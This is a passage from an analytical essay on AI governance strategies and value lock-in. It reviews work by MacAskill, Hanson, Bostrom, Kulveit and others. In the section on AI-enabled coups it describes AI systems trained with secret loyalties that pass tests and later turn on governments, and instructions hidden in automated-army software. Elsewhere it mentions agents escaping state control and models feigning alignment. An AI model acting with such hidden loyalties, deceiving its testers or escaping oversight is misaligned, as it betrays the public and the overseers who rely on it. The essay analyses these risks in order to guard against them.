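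The researchers also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for young people. The simulated people took the authority for an expert, although it only summarised their own views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale.

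In one case, the agents' average view began near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at about 0.9. Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so the language model's tendencies probably pushed them towards the extreme. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics. The simulation therefore illustrates how lock-in could happen, but it is weak evidence about how people would behave.

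Qiu and colleagues looked for this effect in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They arranged the ideas in users' messages in a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas were in the tree. Their main test covered ideas about morality, politics and religion. If chatbots were feeding people's opinions back to them, the trend in diversity should have turned downward whenever a model trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

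On the main measure, diversity fell at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could study. But over the whole period, it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other influences, all six of their measures showed less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why diversity fell. A new version may be better at different tasks, for example, which could change what people ask about.

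Personal AI assistants could also slow moral change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a society in which everyone has an assistant. In the model, circumstances keep changing, and so do the values that suit them best. Users adapt at a rate *w*, but each assistant pulls its user with strength *α* towards its estimate of the user's values. The assistant updates this estimate at a rate *λ*, so the estimate is always slightly out of date and pulls users back towards their past values.

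If circumstances change at a steady pace, users' values lag behind by (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) steps. The table was calculated from the paper's equations for a single user, using the paper's default values of *w* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1 except in the last row. In the last column, institutions also adjust to public opinion, at rate *w*.

| Assistant's pull | Lag behind steady change | Time for the gap to halve after a shock | Pace of social change |
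|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 14 steps | 50% |
| *α* = 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps | 33% |
| *α* = 0.5 | 120 steps | 80 steps | 14% |
| *α* = 0.5, learning five times as fast | 40 steps | 27 steps | 33% |

The last column shows the pace as a share of what it would be if institutions ignored public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues call this slowdown "double stagnation" because people who hold on to old values also hold back their institutions.

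They also describe a "trust trap". At the default learning rate, the assistant stays only 10 steps behind its user however strong its pull, so users find that it agrees with them and keep using it, even when both are far out of date.

Calling this lock-in is somewhat exaggerated. In the basic equations, the gap after a single shock always closes eventually. The simulated population also has no births or deaths, although generational change is one of the main ways real societies change their values. And the model treats every shift in circumstances as one people should adapt to, but, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant that tied people to older values might protect them if society were starting to abandon human rights.

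One proposal is for assistants to influence users less when users' values fall behind the times. But someone would have to decide which values suit the times, and a government could abuse that power. Assistants that learned faster would avoid this problem and, as the last row of the table shows, remove much of the delay.

### Tyranny and well-meant mistakes

The philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a main concern of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes his warning that what happens this century might determine whether the values that govern the future are authoritarian or egalitarian, and exploratory or rigid. A permanent tyranny is the more obvious danger, but kind and sincere people could also make their mistakes permanent.

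The US Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808 and barred any earlier amendment to that clause. If these provisions had had no end date and loyal AI systems had enforced them, later generations couldn't have corrected them.

A modern constitution could contain errors its authors can't yet see. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether those systems are conscious. A society might guarantee freedom and comfort to every human being and still permanently treat conscious machines as property. If those machines could suffer, this would be a moral disaster, even though most people might be content and see no reason to rebel.

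MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as possible before anything becomes permanent. Ideally, humanity would first make itself safe and then spend centuries debating what a good society would be, a period he calls the "long reflection". Until it had finished, it would avoid irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. He also wants free speech and more political experiments, so that better ideas have a chance to spread.

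Some lasting commitments could support this process. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The rule is useful because a temporary majority can't vote it away. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that basic human rights might deserve very long-lasting protection. They also suggest that a good institution could resist all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as by democratic vote or moral reflection.

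People have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox." A permanent right to free speech, unlike a permanent official doctrine, helps later generations find and correct mistakes. But rights need interpretation. A constitution that protects every person leaves open whether a digital mind is a person, and if its drafters also fix the answer, they may make an error permanent.

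### Decay, competition and AI beyond control

Hanson agrees that the long-term future matters but doubts that immortal AI would keep its values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but people keep changing what it does, and old programs stop working as everything around them changes.

Finnveden and colleagues can reply that human organisations cannot bring back their founders, whereas an AI institution could restart its original judges at any time. Restarting judges deals with staff turnover better than with ageing software, because a judge from a million years earlier might not understand the case before it. The institution could avoid this by stopping all change in society, but it would then be poorly prepared for anything unexpected.

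Permanent lock-in would also require extraordinary reliability. An institution with a 1% yearly risk of collapse has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody has tested the proposed safeguards against drift for even a few decades, so confidence in such a low figure has to come from theory.

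But a regime wouldn't have to last nearly that long to do terrible harm. Ten thousand years of tyranny would be a catastrophe for everyone who lived through it, even if freedom returned afterwards.

Hanson also finds it easy to imagine many immortal AI systems competing without any of them taking over. He thinks a takeover would require one AI to leap far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. If competition lasted, values might still stabilize, but they would be the ones that helped their holders survive and grow.

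Finnveden and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap, because the major powers could agree to create a dominant institution. They admit that getting the powers to agree seems a larger obstacle than the cost. They and Hanson largely agree about aliens. He expects any Earth-based power to face alien competitors in about a billion years, and they consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise permanent order.

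Hanson's most important objection to MacAskill's remedy is that a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long reflection might fix its own values forever. MacAskill could answer that a power with narrow duties, such as stopping conquest, is safer than one that tells people how to live. But even a power with narrow duties would need enough strength to overrule any state that tried to dominate the others, and its leaders might misuse that strength.

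In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, offers a different reason to doubt that AI would secure a dictatorship. He argues that autonomous AI is starting to escape every state's control. Some AI agents already run on decentralised networks, where they can manage money and computing power by themselves. Governments are also building AI so deeply into their services that they may be unable to remove it. He considers authoritarian states "just as vulnerable" as democracies, so a dictator who automated his government might lose control of it.

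Veitch's case rests largely on how poorly the law fits AI, since an AI agent isn't a legal person and doesn't fear punishment. That would matter less to a dictator than to a judge, because a dictator can cut the power to a data centre without deciding whether its software broke the law. He would be in danger if the AI could copy itself elsewhere or if his government couldn't function without it. But his subjects wouldn't necessarily be freer if he lost control to the AI.

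Automating its army may make a regime more vulnerable to human enemies. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could seize an automated army through a cyberattack or through instructions that an insider had hidden in its software. Such attacks might make the first AI dictatorships quite unstable. Each new ruler would also take control of the same obedient army, until one of them found a way to secure it.

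## How each strategy could entrench bad values

Strategic advantage would give power to one government or alliance, a moratorium would give it to the states that enforce the ban, and cooperative development would leave it with whoever does best in an economy full of AI. Any of these arrangements could become a bad permanent order, but a safeguard that works for one may be useless for another.

### A winning project and the people who run it

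*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing a career, ranks lasting tyranny somewhat below the most pressing problems because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage would already have taken the first step, so the risk would depend largely on who controlled that state.

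In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom might reveal it. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If it needs only five people and an automated army, the chance is about 95%. The 1% is invented, but the difference would be large with almost any figure.

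Another risk is secret loyalty. Someone in charge of training an AI system could make it serve him while it appeared to serve the public. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every army test and later turn on the government. If developers used a secretly loyal system to build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on to them.

The last risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control the only AI that far exceeds human ability at strategy, weapons design, hacking or persuasion. They could use it to gain power step by step, and the people responsible for stopping them would have no comparable AI.

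A single national project makes exclusive access almost certain. It also gives a disloyal insider only one system to corrupt.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want AI in the army and the civil service to obey the law instead of a particular person. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted system can't take over everything.

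Some of this is hard to reconcile with strategic advantage. A government can't buy from independent suppliers once it has merged them all. Wider sharing also makes theft easier, although the danger depends on what the project shares. For example, a legislative committee could use the project's best model on a secure terminal without holding a copy of its parameters. The committee could ask the model how an official might abuse the model, which would at least reduce the gap in ability between the committee and the people it oversees.

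### Whether democratic oversight would survive

The Manhattan Project is a somewhat encouraging example of oversight returning after lapsing for several years. During the war few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In 1946 Congress put the nuclear programme under a civilian commission and set up its own committee to oversee it.

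But the atomic bomb couldn't do the work of soldiers, judges or tax inspectors. An American president who wanted to ignore Congress in 1946 would still have needed thousands of people to go along with him. When a court rules against a government today, it relies on officials to carry out the ruling. If AI systems did the officials' work, the effect of the ruling would depend on the systems' instructions and who could change them.

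A legislature would have to act early, because the leaders of an AI project might not need the legislature's money or consent once the project had succeeded. Before funding the project, it could require that the AI obey court orders, that no single person be able to alter the AI's instructions, and that outside engineers check both. Elections may also come too late, since an intelligence explosion lasting a year or two could begin and end between two presidential elections.

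Even perfect oversight at home would leave most of the world without a vote, since Americans make up about 4% of humanity. An elected American government with a decisive strategic advantage could impose rules its own voters liked on everyone else, and those voters would have little reason to relax them. Bringing in allied democracies would widen the electorate, but China, India and most of Africa might still have no say.

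Winning could also bring much less power than this. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes a possible outcome in which bottlenecks slow AI progress, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. No country could then dictate terms to the others. A coup at home would still be possible, because overthrowing one's own government takes far less power than overcoming a nuclear-armed rival.

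### Enforcement, surveillance and world government

A moratorium would prevent anyone from winning the race to build advanced AI, but it needs enforcement, and a system that can stop every dangerous project might also be able to suppress all political opposition. The easier the dangerous technology is to make, the more control enforcement requires.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

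His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it. They couldn't remove all the glass and metal either. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter people willing to die to destroy a city, and even one such person in a million would be too many.

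Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very different motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

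General protection against black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and if it finds something suspicious, an officer watches the live video and can send a drone or the police. Expense wouldn't be much of an obstacle. At $140 per person per year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of world output.

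He warns that such a system would help despots prevent rebellions, and that people who knew everything was on record might stop expressing unpopular opinions. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, no country would be free to try something different and show that it worked better.

Building the system would carry some of this risk even if it were left switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. As a partial remedy, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He adds that a well-designed system begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if it replaced a cruder one that governments would otherwise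 set up in a panic. This argument is reasonable if a panic is likely anyway, but a government could use it to justify almost any surveillance.

Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Bryan Caplan is more suspicious of the approach. In highlights from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian states face a dilemma. To last, they need each new leader to believe in the system as firmly as the last. But while freer countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to those countries' ideas or fall dangerously behind. A world government would remove the dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with.

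Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He quoted the figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted it involved guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government, and said that people who want countries to unite against global threats should consider whether unification is "the greater threat".

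Caplan made his estimate long before today's AI, which might solve the problem of succession by providing officials who never lose faith. But a moratorium need not create a world government. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would remain separate countries with their own armies, and each could block the other in the treaty's council. A dissident could still flee from one to the other and compare how people lived. Caplan's warning would apply much more strongly if the treaty's officials acquired their own armed forces, or if one side came to dominate the council.

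### Supervising chips instead of people

Supporters of a moratorium can plausibly reply that restricting AI chips could make total surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom himself thinks that restricting materials can work very well against some dangers, but that it fails when the materials are needed in too many places or are already widespread. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so the chips are currently more like enriched uranium than a common material such as glass.

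An inspector can check a large data centre without reading people's messages or entering their homes. The draft treaty's monitoring of AI researchers would restrict scientific freedom, but mainly for a few thousand people, while the High-tech Panopticon would monitor everyone.

Chip controls could also be abused politically. If chips stopped working unless a regulator renewed their licences, a government could refuse renewal to a hostile newspaper or an opposition party. Several independent bodies could share the power to refuse, following Bostrom's idea of structured transparency, and the meter on the chip could report how much computation it had done without revealing what the computation was about. These safeguards would cost little compared with the rest of a treaty, but they have to be in the design from the start, because a government that already had sole control of licence renewals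 might not want to give it up.

The reply gets weaker as algorithms improve. By the figures used earlier for 16 H100 chips, a home computer a tenth as fast as one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the strictest drafts. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a little over five years of progress would let the same computer train an equally capable model in one year. If a research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, that progress would take about 22 years. The calculation ignores memory limits, which would add to the delay, and faster home computers, which would reduce it.

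Models trained with 10²⁴ operations already exist and haven't caused a catastrophe, so the dangerous level is probably higher. If it were 10²⁷, home computers would reach it about six years after they reach 10²⁴ at the faster rate, and about 26 years after at the slower one. The extra years are valuable, but in every case the chips eventually become like the glass in Bostrom's example, an everyday material that can be used to cause mass destruction.

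The enforcers would then have to search ordinary computers too, or admit that the ban no longer worked. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring home computers, and a treaty could forbid inspections of clusters below a certain size. This would protect privacy but limit how long the moratorium could remain effective. Supporters therefore need either a lasting slowdown in research or enough progress in alignment before the moratorium stops working.

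Frightened governments might also ignore the clause. Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A disaster caused by an AI trained at home could have a similar effect on opinion. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. Most people don't currently see AI research that way, but they might after such a disaster.

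### A halt that outlives its purpose

A moratorium could also preserve the current distribution of power. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets countries keep using existing models, so the countries and companies with the best ones would keep their advantage while latecomers couldn't build anything better. The United States and China would have to approve every amendment.

An AI treaty might fail without special rights for the United States and China, but those rights can be nearly impossible to remove later. In 1945, the founders of the United Nations gave five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council, which helped to get the great powers to join. Amending the Charter requires the consent of all five, and India, now the world's most populous country, still has no permanent seat.

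If a good future depends on advanced AI, a permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. It would be a milder lock-in than tyranny, though, because people could still change their governments, argue about AI and persuade the great powers to end the ban. The danger would be much greater if the organisation that enforced the ban could also suppress people who wanted to lift it.

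A ban that expires unless all parties agree to renew it is much less likely to become permanent, but it also lets a single ambitious government restart the race. Suppose each of two governments independently has a 50% chance of wanting a ban to continue. It will continue 75% of the time if both must agree to end it, but 25% of the time if both must agree to renew it.

A compromise would let the ban on dangerous training continue by default, while the enforcers' special powers would expire unless members renewed them. Inspectors would keep counting chips, but the right to attack data centres or search new kinds of sites would lapse. The two governments could still agree to renew those powers every time, since no treaty can stop all of its strongest members from acting together.

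### Cooperative development and the loss of human influence

With several developers and no dominant project, it's harder for one person to seize total control. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could take power away from people in general, even without a coup, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a conspiracy among machines.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why large institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. One is that people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. A more important reason, they think, is that institutions need people. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on workers, who use their wages to buy what the companies sell. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

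AI could weaken this dependence through a series of individually sensible decisions. A company lets AI handle its investments because competitors that do so react faster. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers more reason to automate. Governments adopt AI for the same reasons, and because they fear falling behind other countries. As AI companies become richer, they can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, and then obtain rules that allow further automation.

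The state's relationship with its citizens would also change. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people, and so have less reason to give them a say. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would have little to fear from protests.

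Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that countries would benefit from strengthening theirs before AI produces most of their income. But the Norwegian state still needs people to teach, nurse, police and serve in the army. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when its government doesn't need people to do this work.

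Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose workers now earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. If the economy grew tenfold and their share fell to 10%, they would earn 100 units. They would be richer, but most of the economy would no longer respond to what they wanted. If the economy only tripled, the same fall in their share would leave them with 30 units, half as much as before. These figures are invented and leave out income from property and welfare payments.

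Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice because life might keep improving. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools for making and sharing art but little influence over the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people struggled to afford necessities.

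Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system is aligned with its owner and does what it's told, because owners are under competitive pressure too. An owner who insists on understanding each decision will lose business to one who doesn't. This argument is convincing for a company in a fierce market, but less so for a government that can set the same rules for every company. It also matters how many people own AI. If a few thousand families owned nearly all of it, humans would still be in charge, but only a small fraction of them.

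*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario and notes that its versions all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by leading voters to elect a government that restricts AI, or by leaving companies with too few customers to pay for the next generation of it. But a country that slowed down for such reasons might lose ground to one that didn't. The scenario therefore looks more plausible where countries compete without common rules, the situation cooperative development is supposed to prevent.

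Possible safeguards include paying every citizen a share of AI profits, reserving judicial and military decisions for people, and taxing automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to measure how much influence people have lost, since a society can't respond to a decline it hasn't noticed. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this decline. A country that adopted strong protections on its own would grow more slowly, so the shared rules of cooperative development would have to cover the economy as well as the safety of AI models.

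### When the first bargain favours incumbents

Another weakness of cooperative development is that the companies and countries that lead at the beginning would help write the rules. They might choose safety standards that only large firms can afford, or ownership rules that suit existing shareholders.

Rapid growth would make an early advantage much more important. Suppose a group owns 1% of the world's wealth and its AI investments grow by 20% a year, while everybody else's wealth grows by 10%. After 50 years the group would own about 44%. By then it could easily afford to defend the original rules. Nobody would need to break a law or stage a coup for this to happen.

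Governments can reduce this danger by reviewing the rules regularly, taxing very large fortunes and keeping the market open to new developers. Regular reviews help only if the reviewers don't depend on the companies they regulate. Keeping the market open conflicts with cooperative development's other aims, because more developers mean more chances for a careless one to cause a disaster.

### Designs that leave room for change

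Several writers have tried to design institutions that would control advanced AI for a while without locking in the long-term future. Each design depends on someone following its rules, so it matters who could break them.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought that MacAskill and Hadshar worked on, presents Intelsat as a better precedent for an international project to build AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments created Intelsat in 1964 as an international organisation for satellite communications. AGI resembles satellite communications in that most of its many uses would probably be commercial rather than military or scientific.

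Intelsat began with interim agreements, which a permanent treaty replaced in 1973. The United States held about 61% of the shares at the start, but the permanent rules allowed no member to cast more than 40% of the votes. So the leading country gave up much of its formal power after less than a decade.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on developing AGI and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He also wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A small group of democracies would found it and ban frontier training outside it. Votes would depend on each member's stake, with the United States at 52%, and members would share control of the chips and the trained models. The founding terms would expire, so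 governments would have to renegotiate them with more experience.

The United States could outvote all the other members on any question that needed only a simple majority. It might also seize the data centres on its own territory. Taking control of a model this way would be harder if the model couldn't run without keys or equipment held in several countries, but a government with enough chips and researchers could train a replacement.

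A related problem is that an expiry date on the founding terms protects the other members only if they still have something to bargain with when it arrives. The United States had good reason to compromise over Intelsat, because a global telephone network is worth little without foreign partners. A country with superintelligence might need no partners. When the terms expired, it would be free of its earlier promises and stronger than when it made them. The other members would be safer if the limits on the leading country continued until a new agreement replaced them.

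Bostrom has proposed a different approach, open global investment. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal controls than usual and would work within rules set by their government, which would also promise not to confiscate foreigners' shares. Willing states could add international agreements. The plan needs no new international organisation, so it might be ready in time if AGI arrived soon.

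Wide ownership would give many countries a financial interest in the project's success and less reason to sabotage it. It would give them less control than it might seem, because small shareholders rarely run a company and poor people can't buy many shares. The host government could still nationalise the companies, and executives whose AI was secretly loyal to them could ignore the shareholders. Bostrom relies mostly on government regulation to prevent such takeovers. That protection depends on the government remaining accountable, and a national project has the same weakness.

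MacAskill's long reflection would protect the future by postponing irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. Anyone able to take those steps alone could override the reflection. Stopping them would require a powerful guardian, which again raises Hanson's worry that the guardian would impose its own values.

Dividing the guardian's power among several states would reduce this danger. Each could have the right to delay an irreversible step but not to order one. This would sometimes block useful changes, and it would fail if the states all wanted the same bad thing. But a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken decision to settle the galaxy under one constitution.

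### Trading extinction risk against lock-in

Safeguards against tyranny can raise the risk of extinction. For example, sharing a dangerous model with more overseers makes theft more likely, and limiting surveillance makes secret projects easier. A simple calculation can show how much extra risk is worth accepting.

Suppose strategy A carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 20% risk of bad lock-in, while strategy B carries a 15% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of bad lock-in. A good future follows otherwise, with a probability of 70% under A and 80% under B. All these figures are invented. If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a locked-in bad future *v*, the expected values are

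A: 0.70 + 0.20*v*

B: 0.80 + 0.05*v*.

B is better when 0.10 is greater than 0.15*v*, which means that *v* is less than two thirds.

| Value of the locked-in future, *v* | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.880 | 0.845 |
| 2/3 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| −1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

In the last row, the locked-in future is as bad as a good future is good, which makes it worse than extinction, and B has a large advantage. A surveillance state in which most people live fairly well might belong in the first row, where A is slightly better.

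More generally, B is better when *v* is less than 1 minus the extra risk of extinction divided by the reduction in the risk of lock-in. Here that threshold is 1 − 5/15, or two thirds. If B carried a 20% risk of extinction instead of 15%, the threshold would fall to one third. At 25% it would fall to zero, and B would be better only if the locked-in future were worse than extinction. Forecasters disagree about the risk of extinction by far more than ten percentage points, so the calculation can't settle the choice between real strategies.

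It does show a problem with the ranking of outcomes that Martin and colleagues used in 2024, which puts avoiding extinction above avoiding a tolerable but disappointing lock-in. Applied strictly, that ranking favours A whenever life in the locked-in future is worth living, even if *v* is only 0.1. But when *v* is 0.1, B has the higher expected value (0.805, compared with 0.72 for A).

The result also depends on how permanent the lock-in is. If the bad future is worth 0.5 but has a 40% chance of collapsing early and giving way to a good one, its expected value rises to 0.7, and A becomes slightly better. Extinction is permanent. Someone who doubts that any regime could last for millions of years should therefore be more willing to risk a bad regime to avoid extinction, as long as that regime would not be worse than extinction while it lasted.

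Two people who agree on every probability in the example could still choose different strategies because they hold different moral views. On the person-affecting view, a comfortable but stagnant world might be worth nearly as much as a good future, because people alive today would lose little, whereas on the impersonal view it could be worth close to zero if it prevented a far larger and better civilisation.

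## How the choice depends on alignment difficulty and time

People who share a moral view can still choose different strategies if they disagree about how hard it will be to align transformative AI and how soon it will arrive. Martin and colleagues based their 2024 comparison on these two questions. They drew a heat map covering alignment difficulty from 1 to 10 and timelines from about 3 years to more than 30, and chose a preferred strategy for each combination.

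### Which strategy suits which conditions

The table follows their written explanation of the map. Where the explanation supports two strategies, both appear.

| Alignment difficulty | About 3 years | Up to 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Moratorium or strategic advantage | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Moratorium or strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
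| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, Martin and colleagues prefer cooperative development at every level of difficulty. Governments would have time to install defences and learn how to regulate, and researchers might find a safer way to build AI. A campaign for a moratorium would also use up political capital long before anyone needed a halt. The argument is less convincing at the highest level of difficulty, where any system trained by deep learning, the method behind today's models, ends up seeking power whatever its developers do. The extra time would then help only if researchers found a different method. Otherwise, cooperative development would only postpone a halt that the world would eventually need.

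When alignment is hard and there is less time, they prefer a moratorium, because progress becomes a "suicide race" in which it doesn't matter which country wins if nobody can control the result.

On short timelines, they rule out cooperative development because states and companies have too much reason to race or break their promises, which leaves strategic advantage and a global moratorium. A single national project could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, which matters most when society has had little time to adapt. But if transformative AI is only about three years away, they see advantages in a moratorium even when alignment is easy, since misuse and war could still cause a catastrophe.

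A moratorium treaty is least likely to be ready in time when AI progress is very fast, because governments need time to agree on it and set up enforcement. Martin and colleagues accept that a moratorium is partly a response to such progress, but suggest that obvious danger might make the major powers act quickly.

The paper's account of strategic advantage is not entirely consistent. In one passage the strategy becomes more attractive as alignment gets easier, and in another as alignment gets harder. Both can be true, because its appeal depends on how well the alternatives would work at each level of difficulty. With four years left and alignment difficulty at level 2, ordinary regulation might be enough to produce trustworthy systems, so cooperative development could still be competitive. At level 5, an AI system might pretend to be aligned. A national project could then put as much effort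 into alignment as its leaders chose, whereas a regulator would have to get several companies to make that effort. At level 9, a lead is useless. On this reading, strategic advantage should look best at moderate difficulty, but the paper's summary recommends it mainly when alignment is easy and timelines are short.

Their advice for the middle of the table is also unclear. For moderate difficulty and timelines of 5 to 20 years, they first call for more sophisticated forms of cooperation. Later they say that at levels 5 and 6 the case for nationalising AI development extends to longer timelines, but they also warn against starting a national sprint too early. For hard alignment, they recommend a moratorium if timelines are medium, but their detailed discussion refers to timelines under ten years. A government that expected transformative AI in 15 years would get no clear advice at level 5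 or level 9.

### What the comparison takes for granted

Martin and colleagues can treat all three strategies as feasible only by assuming that the major powers can negotiate in good faith, governments can slow AI down if the evidence is strong enough, regulators can require meaningful safety tests, and careful projects won't always lose to malicious ones.

The assumption about negotiation had some support in 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that governments with very different political systems are starting to agree on the most catastrophic risks. It cites Bessent's announcement in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But both governments can want that while still racing each other. A moratorium requires them to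 give up something they want for themselves, and their agreement about terrorists is weak evidence that they would.

The comparison also assumes someone who is roughly indifferent between the strategies before considering alignment difficulty and timelines. Martin and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but use it to show which way each fact should move a person's opinion. For example, someone who opposes strategic advantage because it could start a war should oppose it a little less if alignment turns out to be easy and transformative AI is close, but may still reject it.

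The table also builds in assumptions about takeoff speed and whether attackers have an advantage over defenders. Martin and colleagues expect longer timelines to go with a slower takeoff, and harder alignment to favour attackers, because defenders would have fewer AI systems they could trust. They expect short timelines to favour attackers too, because a whole society has to adopt a defence, while an attacker needs only a weapon that works. These assumptions are reasonable but may not hold. If alignment were easy and timelines were ten years, the table would recommend cooperative development even if any graduate student could use AI to design a lethal virus, which would give attackers an overwhelming advantage.

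The choice of strategy also affects timelines. A national sprint shortens them, and a successful moratorium lengthens them. If governments began a moratorium with three years left and maintained it for 20, they would end up in the right-hand column, where cooperative development is preferred. The table's recommendation therefore applies to the present and isn't a reason to keep the same strategy permanently.

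### Whether a modest chance of hard alignment favours a halt

Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and in the online discussion of the paper one reader argued that this uncertainty changes the conclusion. Misalignment could do far more harm than a moratorium, the reader argued, so even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium. In this view, cooperative development and strategic advantage would be better only for someone extremely confident that alignment was easy. The reader made an exception for a moratorium that had a reasonable chance of permanently preventing friendly AI.

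One of the paper's authors agreed in part. He explained that the table gives the best strategy for someone who knows the difficulty and the timeline, and that a model with full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more strongly. But he called a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds" if alignment is feasible. Careful developers would lose their lead, and someone else might build a misaligned system before those developers had any defence against it.

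A calculation with invented values can show what divides them. Suppose that cooperative development is worth 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.3 if it is hard, that a successful moratorium is worth 0.9 in either case, and that a failed attempt leaves the world 0.1 worse off than never trying. If *p* is the chance that alignment is hard, cooperative development has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.6*p*. A successful moratorium therefore gains 0.6*p*, and a failed one loses 0.1. If *q* is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

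*q* × 0.6*p* > (1 − *q*) × 0.1,

which means that

*q* > 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6*p*).

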